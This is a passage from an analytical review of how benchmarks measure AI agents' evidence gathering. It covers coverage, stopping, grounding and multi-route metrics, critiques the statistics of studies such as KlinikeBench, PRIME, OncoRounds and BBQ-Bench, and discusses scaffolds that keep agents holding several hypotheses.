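An agent can correctly guess that the alternator is why the car would not start without buying any evidence. A graph of accuracy against cost then ranks it above an agent that spent 21 dollars finding out. A blind guesser would lose this advantage over many cars, but language models often guess well, so a high score may include many answers for which the agent had little evidence.

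Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, measured how often such luck hides a mistake. Qwen3-32B, an open model, had to decide whether a table of five candidates contained exactly one that met certain conditions. The table left out one relevant value, which the model could look up with a single call. The instructions told the model to treat missing values as unknown and not to make assumptions. Bronder gave every table two possible hidden values, one that made the obvious candidate right and one that made it wrong. In 64 cases where the model needed the missing value, it gave a definite answer without looking 21 times. Eleven of those answers were right, so scoring accuracy alone would have counted only the other ten as mistakes.

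A program can detect these answers without knowing the hidden value. It tries every value the field could have, and if the correct answer changes, the model should have looked. This requires a task small enough for the program to check every possibility. How often the mistake occurs also depends on the model. In a larger experiment, Qwen made it in 33 of 512 responses and Google's Gemma 4 in none.

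### How much evidence the agent obtained

Most tests need a cruder measure. Evidence coverage is the share of the available or required evidence that the agent obtained. Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, split 1,000 medical cases into single facts and calculated

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\hat{E} \cap E|}{|E|},$$

where $E$ is the set of relevant facts in a case and $\hat{E}$ the set that the agent obtained. Averaged over their five sources of cases, GPT-5 obtained 43.9% of the facts and diagnosed 56.8% of the patients correctly. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, obtained 50.1% of the facts but diagnosed only 22.3% correctly.

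Long and colleagues then combined the two models' strengths by having Qwen2.5-7B ask the questions and GPT-5-mini make the diagnosis. They used a scaffold that sends the agent back for more evidence when its diagnosis lacks support. The pair was correct in 58.2% of cases, compared with 51.5% when GPT-5-mini did both jobs.

Low coverage can mean that an agent was careless or that it was efficient, because the measure counts every fact equally. An agent that buys only the car's running voltage has a quarter of the evidence and can name the alternator, while one that buys the other three facts still can't rule out a defective new battery. Long and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of facts can justify the same diagnosis. *MedConsultBench* (2026) counts only the minimum information needed for a diagnosis, and separately scores how much low-value information the agent asked for. That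 is closer to what a designer wants to know, but it requires someone to decide which information is necessary.

### When the agent stopped, and how sure it was

Once a designer has defined sufficient evidence, it is easy to count the requests an agent makes after obtaining it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, did this with software repairs that they had deliberately blocked, for example by making the source files read-only. For each obstacle, they listed the signs that should tell an agent it needs outside help. If the agent has seen these signs by step $t^*$, makes $N_{\text{post}}$ further calls, and may take at most $B$ steps, then

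$$S = \frac{N_{\text{post}}}{B - t^*}$$

is the share of its remaining budget that it used after it should have stopped. Agents obtained sufficient evidence in 98.6% of the runs that required outside help, but 33.5% of those runs continued until the budget ran out.

In diagnosis, it is harder to know when there is enough evidence, because one more test might reveal a rarer disease. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-searching as searching more than the gain in accuracy justifies, and argues that the threshold depends on the field. An agent should stop early in casual conversation, but a longer search may be justified in medicine, and legal research requires exhaustive coverage.

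An agent's final confidence helps to show whether it stopped because it thought it knew the answer. But an agent that finishes 90% sure that the alternator is at fault may have been 90% sure before it measured anything. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) therefore records an answer and a confidence level after every turn. In its tasks, each turn narrows the possibilities, so confidence should rise and come closer to actual accuracy. In a test with misleading early evidence, a good agent's confidence would sometimes have to fall. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) trains a model to estimate its chance of success before it answers, using the same problems with different amounts of evidence. The model can then use this estimate to decide whether to answer or gather more evidence.

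### Whether the evidence supports the answer

An agent may obtain the right evidence and still base its answer on something else. Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, tested this with 220 tasks on English and Korean websites, such as finding compact furniture for occasional guests. For each task, people listed the information that an answer would need. An answer earns full credit only if it completes the task ($s$), the agent saw the required information ($e$), and that information supports the main claims ($g$). Each of these is 1 or 0, and the grounded success rate over the set of tasks $T$ is

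$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} s(t)\,e(t)\,g(t).$$

Gemini's browsing agent, the best of the six tested, completed 83.2% of the tasks but had a grounded success rate of 48.6%. In 12.7% of tasks it gave a successful-looking answer without having seen the required information. In another 21.8% it had seen the information but made claims that went beyond it. One agent reported that WebMD, a health website, recognises burnout as a real medical condition, after seeing only a page of loosely related search results. Nam and colleagues note that their strict rule may give too little credit to answers that combine evidence with reasonable common sense.

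Even a flawless transcript can't prove that the evidence determined the answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, point out that two agents could take the same steps on one dataset but respond differently if the data changed. They therefore ran agents on altered copies of the data for 18 biology questions, with the decisive evidence removed in one copy and reversed in another. To earn credit, an agent had to answer the original question correctly, change or qualify its answer when the evidence was missing, and follow the evidence when it was reversed.

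Agents built on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it, but earned credit on only 41%. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data and named it anyway as "the only option left". When Zhang and Li hid the gene names on ten tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, which suggests that prior knowledge had kept the agents from following the data in some runs. The measure may be slightly too strict, because an agent that uses the remaining data to rule out every other option has some evidence for its answer. In the car example, the designer could change the running voltage from 12.1 to 14.2 volts and see whether the agent still blames the alternator.

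### KlinikeBench: four conditions for a pass

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines an outcome measure with several process measures in a single pass mark. Clinicians from Canada and China wrote its 333 cases, which cover 304 diagnoses. The agent questions a patient played by GPT-5.4-mini, uses clinical tools, and records a diagnosis. It has 32 turns, including tool calls, and can talk to the patient in at most ten of them.

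Each case has a hidden list of required tools and of topics that the agent must ask about, typically five tools and four topics. The result for case $i$ is

$$s_i = D_i\,W_i\,A_i\,\mathbf{1}[H_i = 1].$$

$D_i$ is 1 if the diagnosis is correct, $W_i$ is 1 if the agent used every required tool, and $A_i$ is 1 if the details of its actions meet the rules for the case. $H_i$ is the share of the must-ask topics that the agent raised, and the last factor is 1 only if it raised all of them. The product $s_i$ is 1 if the agent meets all four conditions and 0 otherwise, and the pass rate is the average of $s_i$.

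The table shows eight of the 31 models, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Used all required tools | Must-ask topics raised | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7 | 44.1 | 89.9 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7 | 49.8 | 84.4 | 28.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4 | 39.3 | 88.0 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 53.2 | 73.5 | 23.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.2 | 48.7 | 84.7 | 23.4 |
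| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8 | 53.8 | 76.5 | 18.9 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 29.4 | 13.8 | 87.8 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.4 | 8.7 | 78.3 | 3.6 |

The 31 models averaged 73.6% on diagnosis, but their average pass rate was only 13.4%. They failed mainly because they didn't use all the required tools. Claude Opus 5 did so in only 44.1% of cases, so its pass rate could not have exceeded that. The figures for must-ask topics look better partly because they are averaged over topics. An agent that missed one of four topics in 40% of cases would still score 90%, but it would fail every one of those cases.

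The pass rate measures more than evidence gathering. The tools include prescriptions, referrals and follow-up plans as well as tests, and the scoring program checks only whether the name of each required tool appears in the record. Some test orders return an acknowledgement but no result, so an agent can fail for omitting a test that would have given it no information. Cases can also list forbidden tools, but the software doesn't offer these to the agent, so the evaluation can't show whether the agent would have used them.

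### Other judges, other patients and more turns

Fang and colleagues used 50 of the cases to test how much the results depend on the set-up. They first had four models judge the must-ask topics in the same transcripts from eight agents. Three of the judges ranked GPT-6 Astra first or tied for first, and the fourth ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first. The overall order changed little, but GPT-6 Astra's pass rate ranged from 20% to 32% depending on the judge.

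Changing the model that played the patient had larger effects. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 8% of the cases with the usual patient and 24% when GPT-5.4 played the patient. But a new patient requires new conversations, so chance also affects the scores. In a separate experiment on turn limits, Sonnet 5 passed 20% with the usual patient and judge, apparently on the same 50 cases. Claude Opus 5's score also varied, from 24% in one experiment to 34% in the other.

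Differences this large are unsurprising with 50 cases. If an agent passes a share $p$ of $n$ cases, the margin of error at the 95% level is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 0.13.$$

A measured pass rate of 30% is therefore compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 43%. The table shows pass rates, in percent, under different limits on total turns.

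| Model | 32 turns | 45 turns | 60 turns | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 34 | 32 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 36 | 40 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 22 | 14 | 20 |
| Grok 4.7 | 22 | 50 | 38 | 30 |

Running the same cases under each limit removes some of the error, but the intervals are still wide. GPT-6 Astra, for example, gained 8 points without a limit, with an interval of −2 to +20. For every model except Grok 4.7, the differences from the 32-turn result could easily be due to chance.

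Grok gained 28 points with 45 turns (interval 16 to 40), and the share of cases in which it used all the required tools rose from 46% to 80%. It probably ran out of turns under the usual limit. But its score then fell to 30% with no limit, which is hard to explain if it only needed more turns, so luck probably accounts for part of the gain. The limit of ten turns with the patient stayed the same throughout, so the experiment can't show whether agents would benefit from asking the patient more questions.

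With all 333 cases, the margin of error for a single pass rate is about 5 points. Claude Opus 5 leads Opus 5.5 by two cases.

### A one-shot version without the test results

Fang and colleagues also gave five models a single prompt and scored only the diagnosis. GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher in conversation than from the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini 8.7 points higher, and GPT-4o-mini 2.4 points higher. DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 63.9% to 29.4%, and the smaller DeepSeek-v4-flash fell from 64.2% to 18.0%.

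The prompt held only an intake summary, with the patient's complaint, its severity and duration, medical and family history, medications and allergies. In conversation, the agent could also ask about other symptoms and, in some cases, obtain test results. The gains therefore do not mean that having to ask for evidence makes a diagnosis easier. Unlike the one-shot version in *Hx2Dx*, this prompt left out evidence that the agent could obtain in conversation, so the difference between the prompt and conversation scores is not a gathering loss.

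DeepSeek's fall is more informative, because it did much worse when it could get more evidence. Missing parts of the patient's history probably didn't cause the fall, since DeepSeek-v4-pro raised 87.8% of the must-ask topics, almost the same share as GPT-6 Astra. Its failure to use the required tools doesn't explain the fall either, because GPT-5.3 Codex used them even less often and still diagnosed 84.4% of patients correctly. DeepSeek may have had trouble with the long conversation or with the commands for using the tools and recording a diagnosis.

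### Valid shortcuts and box-ticking

GPT-5.3 Codex may have been careless, or it may have recognised diseases from less evidence than the clinicians expected. The pass rate doesn't distinguish between the two, which is an objection to scoring agents on lists of required steps. If the designer of the car test required the battery's age, its voltage and the running measurement, an agent that went straight to the running measurement would find the fault for 15 dollars but fail the test. In KlinikeBench, the agent must raise every must-ask topic itself, so it fails the case if it skips a question because the patient has already volunteered the answer.

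In medicine, though, skipping a step can cause harm. A doctor who correctly diagnoses an infection but never asks about allergies may prescribe a dangerous drug. The clinicians who wrote the cases set out to describe a proper assessment, which includes more than the diagnosis. Requiring all the steps is reasonable for an agent that will see patients, but skipping one is weak evidence that the agent lacked grounds for its diagnosis.

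Lists can also reward an agent that makes the required requests but still answers wrongly. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a very small model, on 1,235 successful transcripts from stronger models. On 50 held-out cases, the trained model used all the required tools in 33% of cases, up from 3%, and asked about 77.5% of the must-ask topics, up from 39.7%. Its diagnoses improved less, from 26% to 39% correct.

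After some further training, both Qwen3-4B and GPT-6 Astra passed a case of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. GPT-6 Astra asked focused questions, explained why the patient needed to go into hospital, and recorded a specific diagnosis with low confidence. Qwen3-4B covered the same topics but began to produce garbled statements. It gave no diagnosis until it ran out of turns, and then recorded a broad one with high confidence. Fang and colleagues present the case as a warning about their own test. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, but none of the four conditions would detect this kind of failure.

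Examiners of medical students have the same problem. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* notes that checklists often fail to capture why someone performed poorly, while an expert's overall rating can be subjective and biased. Some earlier studies found that overall ratings were better at measuring growing competence. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, however, compared the two methods on 45 physicians performing heart scans and found that both distinguished levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. The checklist scored each item on a five-point scale, which may have helped. A test for agents could also use a scale to grade how well the agent asked about a topic, and a clinician could read a sample of the passing transcripts.

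A more direct way to answer the objection about shortcuts is to specify what the agent must find out and let it choose how. The checks in EVIDENT do this. For a question about a protection plan, they might require the agent to find the plan's price and coverage but not to visit any particular page. When two people independently wrote the requirements for 50 of the tasks, they agreed on 48, so at least for everyday questions the requirements do not depend much on who writes them.

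### Several routes to a warranted conclusion

Some conclusions can be supported by more than one set of evidence. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) builds on this idea with SUFFICE, a benchmark of 938 tasks that use public records of software flaws, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. In a typical example, a company will investigate a report of a software flaw if the report has a description and either (a) a severity rating and a reviewed advisory or (b) a link to a published advisory. Each acceptable combination is a route, and a conclusion is warranted when the agent has checked every item on at least one route to it.

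Scoring the requests as well as the answer separates two mistakes that would look the same on a list of required steps. The agent may accept the report even though the reviewed advisory is missing, which leaves its conclusion unsupported. It may also give up without looking for the link and miss a conclusion that it could have justified.

PRIME is a control program that can run alongside the agent. It records every check and blocks any conclusion that has no complete route. It can also point the agent to routes that are still open, or run the remaining checks itself when the agent stops. Khosravi and Huo tested it on 480 of the tasks with Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model. The score in the table gives more credit for stronger true conclusions and none for false ones. Because the records often don't support the strongest conclusion, the highest possible average is 59.2.

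| Agent | False conclusion | Conclusion without enough checks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 13.0% | 56.9% | 17.9 |
| Agent shown the routes and its own results | 26.7% | 28.3% | 38.0 |
| PRIME, blocking only | 0% | 0% | 30.1 |
| PRIME, blocking and pointing to open routes | 0% | 0% | 45.5 |
| PRIME, also running the remaining checks | 0% | 0% | 59.2 |

The plain agent reached a true conclusion without enough checks in about 44% of all tasks, partly because nobody had told it what the routes were. When the agent could see the routes and its own results, conclusions without enough checks were half as common, but nearly all the remaining ones were false. It also reported a conclusion in 99% of the tasks that supported one, compared with 59% for the plain agent. In 67 tasks, it reported a conclusion even though its record showed a failed check on every route.

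The zeros follow from the design, since the rules PRIME uses to block conclusions also determine the score, and its checks always return the true values. When a language model judged passages of text instead, false conclusions reappeared in 4.6% of 240 tasks, or 0.8% if a second judgement had to agree. The rules can also be wrong. Khosravi and Huo had a model write the routes from an American regulation on reporting clinical trial results, and it left out some deadline extensions. Of the 70 unsupported conclusions in the largest test of these rules, 55 involved such an extension.

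Blocking alone also made the agent less useful, because it often gave a weaker conclusion when it could have reached a stronger one. A score that only counts unsupported conclusions would not reflect this, and an agent that never concludes anything would get a perfect score.

### Answering, asking or handing over

When the evidence is insufficient, an agent can look for more or pass the case to a person. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, studied this choice with 50 synthetic medical cases. They showed the models each case with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its evidence, for 200 situations in total, without saying how much was missing. The model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or hand the case to a clinician. If it asked, it chose one fact from a list of those hidden, and then had to make a diagnosis or hand the case over.

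Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed on which action to take in 137 of the 200 situations. When all the evidence had already been provided, Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen requested more evidence in half of them. Qwen had no information that none was left, so its requests were not necessarily unreasonable, but they show how much the models differ in the amount of evidence they request.

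Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen's choice of question was useful. In the 105 situations where it asked and could get a reply, they compared the fact it chose with one drawn at random. Qwen made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after the chosen fact and 57.1% after the random one. But 64.8% of its diagnoses were correct after the chosen fact, compared with 66.7% after the random one. Choosing the fact may have led Qwen to make a diagnosis more often, but there is no sign that it made those diagnoses more reliable. Even the difference in how often it made a diagnosis could be chance, and each comparison used only one random draw.

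The researchers then gave Qwen the same situations with only two options, to diagnose or abstain. It made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With all three options, it avoided 14 of those wrong diagnoses, mostly by handing over, but it also missed 43 of the correct ones. It gained 15 correct diagnoses in situations where it had abstained with two options. Some of the missed diagnoses may be due to the test's rules, which ended a run without a diagnosis whenever Qwen asked for evidence and none was left. This happened 25 times.

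The cases come with a correct diagnosis but not a correct action, so Yang and Wu can't say which handovers were appropriate. A designer who knows the probability of each reply, as in the game with three boxes, could use backward induction to work out the correct actions. The designer would first have to set a penalty for a wrong diagnosis and another for using a clinician's time.

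## Finding out why an agent failed

Several different mistakes can lead an agent to wrongly blame the battery for the car that would not start. It may name the battery without measuring anything, spend most of its money on the overnight test, or stop after the battery reading. It may also take the running measurement, which points to the alternator, and blame the battery anyway. All these runs score zero, but a developer would have to fix something different in each.

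### Sorting the failures

A designer should first set aside failures that have nothing to do with the agent's requests. If the model also gets the case wrong on the one-shot counterpart, it probably lacks the knowledge. If the responder refused a sensible request, or the budget was too small to buy sufficient evidence, the test is at fault. To diagnose the other failed runs, the designer needs the log of requests and replies and a list of the sets of evidence that would justify the right answer.

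| Failure | What the log contains | Experiment that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked | No requests | Make requests free, or require one |
| Asked for the wrong thing | Requests, but no sufficient evidence and too little budget left to get it | Supply a better interviewer's evidence |
| Ignored what it got | Sufficient evidence and a wrong answer | Restate the evidence in a new prompt, or reverse it |
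| Stopped too early | No sufficient evidence, but enough budget left to get it | Make the agent continue |
| Stopped too late | Sufficient evidence long before the end | Ask for a provisional answer after every reply |

The experiments are needed because a log often fits more than one explanation. An agent that never asked may not have noticed that something was missing, or it may have thought the price was too high. If it still doesn't ask when requests are free, price was not the reason.

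An agent that had sufficient evidence may have misread it, or lost track of it in a long conversation. If a new copy of the model answers correctly from a short summary of the same replies, the long conversation caused the failure. If the agent gives the same answer after the designer reverses the reading that determines the correct answer, it was not using that reading.

Making an agent continue shows whether it only stopped too early or also chose its requests badly. This barely helped the weaker models in GSM-Agent, so stopping early was not their main problem. Passing one model's interviews to another, as in *Hx2Dx*, tests the choice of requests more directly. The designer can also have the agent list its hypotheses after every reply. The list shows whether the agent never thought of the alternator, or thought of it but planned badly and made no request to test it.

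An agent that stops too late may only waste money, or it may also abandon a correct answer. The designer can detect the second problem by asking for provisional answers in a copy of the conversation, so that the questions don't affect the run.

Many failed runs contain several mistakes. To find the one that caused the failure, the designer can restart the run just before a suspected mistake, change only that action, and let the agent continue from there several times. If the agent now usually succeeds, that mistake was probably the cause.

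### OncoRounds: blood cancer in three rounds

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) attribute most failures on their test, OncoRounds, to poor information gathering. A specialist wrote the test's 20 cases of blood cancer and related diseases from scratch to reduce the risk that models had seen them in training. Each case has three rounds: a first visit, a hospital stay, and a final stage in which genetic results become available. In every round, the agent requests one piece of information at a time until it commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

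Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.1%, the highest of 32 models. This score is the average of its marks for diagnosis (84.2%), alternatives (55.2%) and treatment (65.1%), with half marks for partly correct answers, so it isn't the percentage of patients the model diagnosed correctly.

On average, the models obtained 56.8% of the available items in the first round, 56.7% in the second and 25.7% in the third. They averaged 7.5 requests in the first round but only 1.8 in the last, and some did not read genetic results that matter for choosing a treatment. Many of the models apparently stopped too early. A cap on requests is unlikely to explain the drop, since they had made far more requests earlier.

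Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge. OncoRounds can't show this, because it has no one-shot version in which the model gets all the evidence at the start. A model that recognises leukaemia but not its subtype may have skipped the genetic test, or it may not know the classification.

### Does asking for more help?

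In OncoRounds, models with higher coverage had higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.69 across the 32 models. The average number of requests correlated with overall score almost as strongly, at about 0.65 when calculated from the study's tables. But in *Hx2Dx*, taking more turns did not distinguish the accurate models, and most models took slightly more turns on the cases they got wrong.

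These findings are compatible. A turn in *Hx2Dx* may bring no evidence, for example when the agent requests a test that nobody did, whereas coverage in OncoRounds counts only items the agent obtained. The most accurate interviewer in *Hx2Dx* also requested the most tests. In addition, the correlation compares different models, while the finding about wrong cases compares cases for the same model, so a model can ask more than other models and still ask most about the patients it finds hardest.

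The correlation doesn't show that a model would improve by requesting more evidence, because stronger models may both request more and reason better. Kimi K2 Thinking made 3.0 requests per round and scored 59.0%, while Llama 3.3 70B made 4.1 and scored 40.2%. An experimenter could test whether the low coverage in the last round lowered the score by making the same model request more items in that round and seeing whether its score rises.

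### Did the models cling to their first diagnosis?

Braitsch and colleagues also compared each model's first and last diagnoses, in 630 pairs of model and case. Of 323 wrong first diagnoses, 212 (65.6%) were still wrong at the end, and of 307 correct ones, 151 (49.2%) were still correct. They write that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, but the ratio is only 1.3. Wrong diagnoses did persist nearly twice as often as models corrected them (65.6% against 34.4%).

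Even the smaller difference is weak evidence that models cling to their first idea. The 323 "wrong" diagnoses include 216 that were partly correct, and the standard for a correct answer rose between rounds. In one case, the first-round reference was multiple myeloma under treatment. The last-round reference also gave the stage, the risk group, resistance to three classes of drugs and the likely cause of the patient's low blood counts, so a model that correctly answered "multiple myeloma" in every round would count as having got worse. Of the 29 models that were correct at first, 26 no longer got full marks.

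Three such cases account for 70 of the 156 diagnoses that went from correct to wrong or partly correct. Braitsch and colleagues acknowledge that later rounds demanded more detail, and fairly describe the problem as a failure to refine the diagnosis. But that failure could result from not requesting the genetic tests, misreading them, or lacking information about what detail the grader required.

The study names three biases as the dominant failures: settling for the first plausible explanation, anchoring on an early impression, and premature closure. This claim is based on 93 annotations in 1,008 pieces of written reasoning from 17 models. The annotator, Claude Opus 4.6, found none of the error types on its list in more than 91% of those pieces. It also had the highest score as a test-taker, although it did record two errors in its own reasoning. Its list left out incomplete investigations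 and missed findings because other parts of the study measured them, so the annotations can't show how common poor evidence gathering was compared with other failures.

The same annotator rated 91.1% of the reasoning at least 6 out of 10, a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning. An agent can reason well from the evidence it has and still lack the result that would change its answer, so a well-reasoned trace does not rule out a failure in gathering evidence.

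### How much a trace reveals about reasoning

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for reasoning failures in a much larger experiment. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks had a fairly clear procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying unknown ions by adding reagents and watching for colour changes.

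The agents scored close to the maximum on some guided procedures, but even the best agent scored below 60% on the broadest versions of two hypothesis-driven tasks. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and link the steps that depended on one another. In 68% of traces, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. The agent revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of traces, and used several independent tests to assess the same hypothesis in just 7%.

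Two experts checked the annotating model's labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them, so the labels seem to describe the written traces well. But the traces may be a poor record of the agent's reasoning. If an agent uses a result without mentioning it again, the annotating model finds no link and counts the result as ignored. The rates for different tasks suggest that this matters. The model found ignored evidence in 82% of traces on procedural tasks, where agents did best, and in 60% on hypothesis-driven tasks. Many results in a procedure only confirm that a step worked, so the agent may have nothing to say about them.

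The 26% figure has a similar weakness, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to revise it. Reversing the evidence, as Zhang and Li did, is a more convincing test of whether an agent uses it.

An experiment in the same study gives better evidence of where the agents failed. Ríos-García and colleagues started new runs with steps copied from earlier successful ones, including the replies. On procedural tasks, one or two copied steps were enough to improve the results. On tasks that involved identifying ions, working out molecules from spectra or planning chemical syntheses, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run. The agents therefore struggled to choose or interpret the later steps of these tasks, even after a good start.

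The study also reports the chance that an agent succeeds in every one of $k$ attempts. For ions and spectra, this fell below 5% within four to six attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance is $p^k$, so an agent that is right half the time succeeds in all of five attempts with probability

$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03.$$

The steep fall is therefore roughly what we would expect from a middling success rate, and isn't evidence of an additional fault. It still matters to a laboratory that needs the agent to be right every time.

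All the models in the study are old by late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B from 2025. The rates may be quite different for newer models.

### Tests with a known good strategy

If a simple program can do well within the budget, the test is feasible and the designer can compare the agent's requests with the program's. *Failing to Explore* uses this method in three games, in which an agent has to search a tree, find the highest point of a hidden curve, or set 15 switches to satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible.

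The curve has seven low hills and one tall, narrow one. A simple algorithm spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range and makes the rest near the highest point found so far. In one failed run, the small model Qwen2.5-7B spread only its first six queries over the range and made the other 42 near the low hills. It failed because it looked in the wrong places, even though it had enough budget and used the replies.

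The table shows scores with 48 queries, as a share of the maximum. In the last column, the model had four separate runs of 12 queries, and the best result counted.

| Game | Simple algorithm | GPT-5, one run | GPT-5, four short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Tree | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Switches | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Starting over helped GPT-5 a lot in the tree game, where one early choice can use up the whole budget, but made little difference in the other games. Larger budgets helped the models less than they helped the algorithms.

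The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The researchers designed the games to penalize early commitment and chose algorithms that explore widely. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. More reasoning might not have helped, though, because GPT-5 mini did worse on the curve and the tree with medium reasoning than with minimal.

Number guessing allows an even clearer diagnosis. In AR-Bench, the benchmark in *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025), models tried to find a secret four-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the model learned how many digits were in the right place and how many were correct but misplaced. There are 5,040 possible numbers, so the initial uncertainty is $\log_2 5040 \approx 12.3$ bits. Each guess has 14 possible replies and provides at most $\log_2 14 \approx 3.8$ bits, so a player needs at least four replies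 to be sure of the number. A short program that guesses only numbers consistent with all earlier replies needs far fewer than the 25 rounds allowed.

GPT-4o found the number in only 35% of games. When Llama 3.1 70B had 100 rounds instead of 25, its success rate rose only from 8% to 18%, so the limit on rounds was not the main obstacle. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o misunderstood the feedback in 61% of its failed games. In 55%, it found a correct digit but failed to work out the digit's position. Many failed games therefore involved both misread feedback and poorly chosen guesses.

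The researchers also gave several models the same record of questions and answers. The larger models generally drew better conclusions from it, which confirms that interpreting evidence is a separate skill from obtaining it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the method works with any model.

### BBQ-Bench: better than students, but still fixated

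Newer models do much better on some tasks of this kind. Wu, Zhang and Zhang built BBQ-Bench in late 2025 from 20 hidden functions, half on numbers and half on strings of letters. The agent submits inputs, sees the outputs and has to predict those for new inputs. Gemini 3 Pro solved 92.5% of the tasks, and both it and GPT-5.1 beat the average of 12 first-year students at MIT. Gemini needed only three queries to identify $3a - 10b + 5c$, the minimum for a linear function with three unknown coefficients.

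Runs often failed because the agent formed a false hypothesis early on. For example, one function shifts the alphabetically lowest letter in a string forward one place in the alphabet, the next lowest two places, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept submitting strings already in alphabetical order. In those strings, ranking the letters alphabetically gives the same order as reading them from left to right, so the outputs fitted its false hypothesis that a letter's position determined its shift.

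For most of the run, GPT-4.1 made requests that could not distinguish its hypothesis from the true rule. On the nineteenth query it finally submitted an unsorted string, and the output contradicted its hypothesis, but it ignored the result and kept the hypothesis. GPT-5.1 also used many queries on strings too similar to reveal the rule, and in one task it was still pursuing a false pattern after 100 queries.

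Agents sometimes seemed to do worse with more evidence. On the letter-shifting task, GPT-4.1 guessed the function in 13 of 200 attempts (6.5%) when it saw only the initial examples. In ten longer runs that also allowed queries, 4 of its 182 guesses were correct (2.2%). Wu and colleagues suspected that false ideas in its notes were to blame, so they stopped passing the notes from one round to the next. GPT-4.1 did no better, with one correct guess in 219, and they conclude that the additional data misled it.

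That may be right, but successful runs end early, so most of the guesses come from runs where the model was stuck. If we count runs instead of guesses, GPT-4.1 succeeded in four of the ten runs with notes, much more often than with the examples alone. The result also comes from one task and an older model.

BBQ-Bench has other limits. GPT-5.1 had only two attempts at each task, and Gemini 3 Pro had four. The agents could also get hints from the test inputs. In one task, the correct rule was whether a string contained "ab". GPT-5.1 had been considering repeated letters, but switched to that rule when it saw how many of the test strings contained "ab". Asking the agent to state the rule would prevent this.

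### Explicit lists of hypotheses

If an agent settles on one hypothesis too soon, a scaffold can make it keep several. *SHELDON* (Joshi, Shethia and Lam, 2026) describes a scaffold of the same name that has the model maintain separate lists of hypotheses and observations. In each round, the model tests the hypotheses one by one, then looks for evidence that distinguishes them. It also looks for observations that no hypothesis explains and uses them to propose new hypotheses. The model can't use a new observation to refute a hypothesis until it has encountered that observation again, which protects against a single misreading.

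One case involved two simultaneous faults in an online shop. The model found that payment errors began at 20:35 while testing one hypothesis, and found a message about an invalid token while testing another. It combined these findings to form a new hypothesis about the payment service.

Joshi and colleagues compared SHELDON with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. All three used the same model, tools and maximum budget. On 50 medical cases with hidden records, SHELDON diagnosed 84% correctly, Codex 76% and ReAct 72%. SHELDON's lead over ReAct is only six cases and could be luck. SHELDON also found every cause in 20 of 30 software incidents, while the others each did so in 12, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

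The incidents also show whether an agent missed true causes because it never listed them or because it never tested them. Of the 77 true causes, SHELDON listed 59 and tested 58. GoS, another scaffold that records hypotheses and evidence, listed 36 and tested only 23, so it never listed 41 causes and left another 13 untested.

Removing the list of observations lowered SHELDON's results to 70% on the medical cases and 53.3% on the incidents, which supports the idea behind the list. However, Joshi and colleagues found no link between the number of distinct ideas on a task and success, so a longer list is not necessarily better. Agents with the same maximum budget can also spend different amounts. On one program-improvement task, SHELDON spent about $14 to reach its best result, while ReAct and Codex each spent less than $1. Some of SHELDON's advantage on the incidents may also come from doing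 more work.

### Auditing beliefs against the evidence

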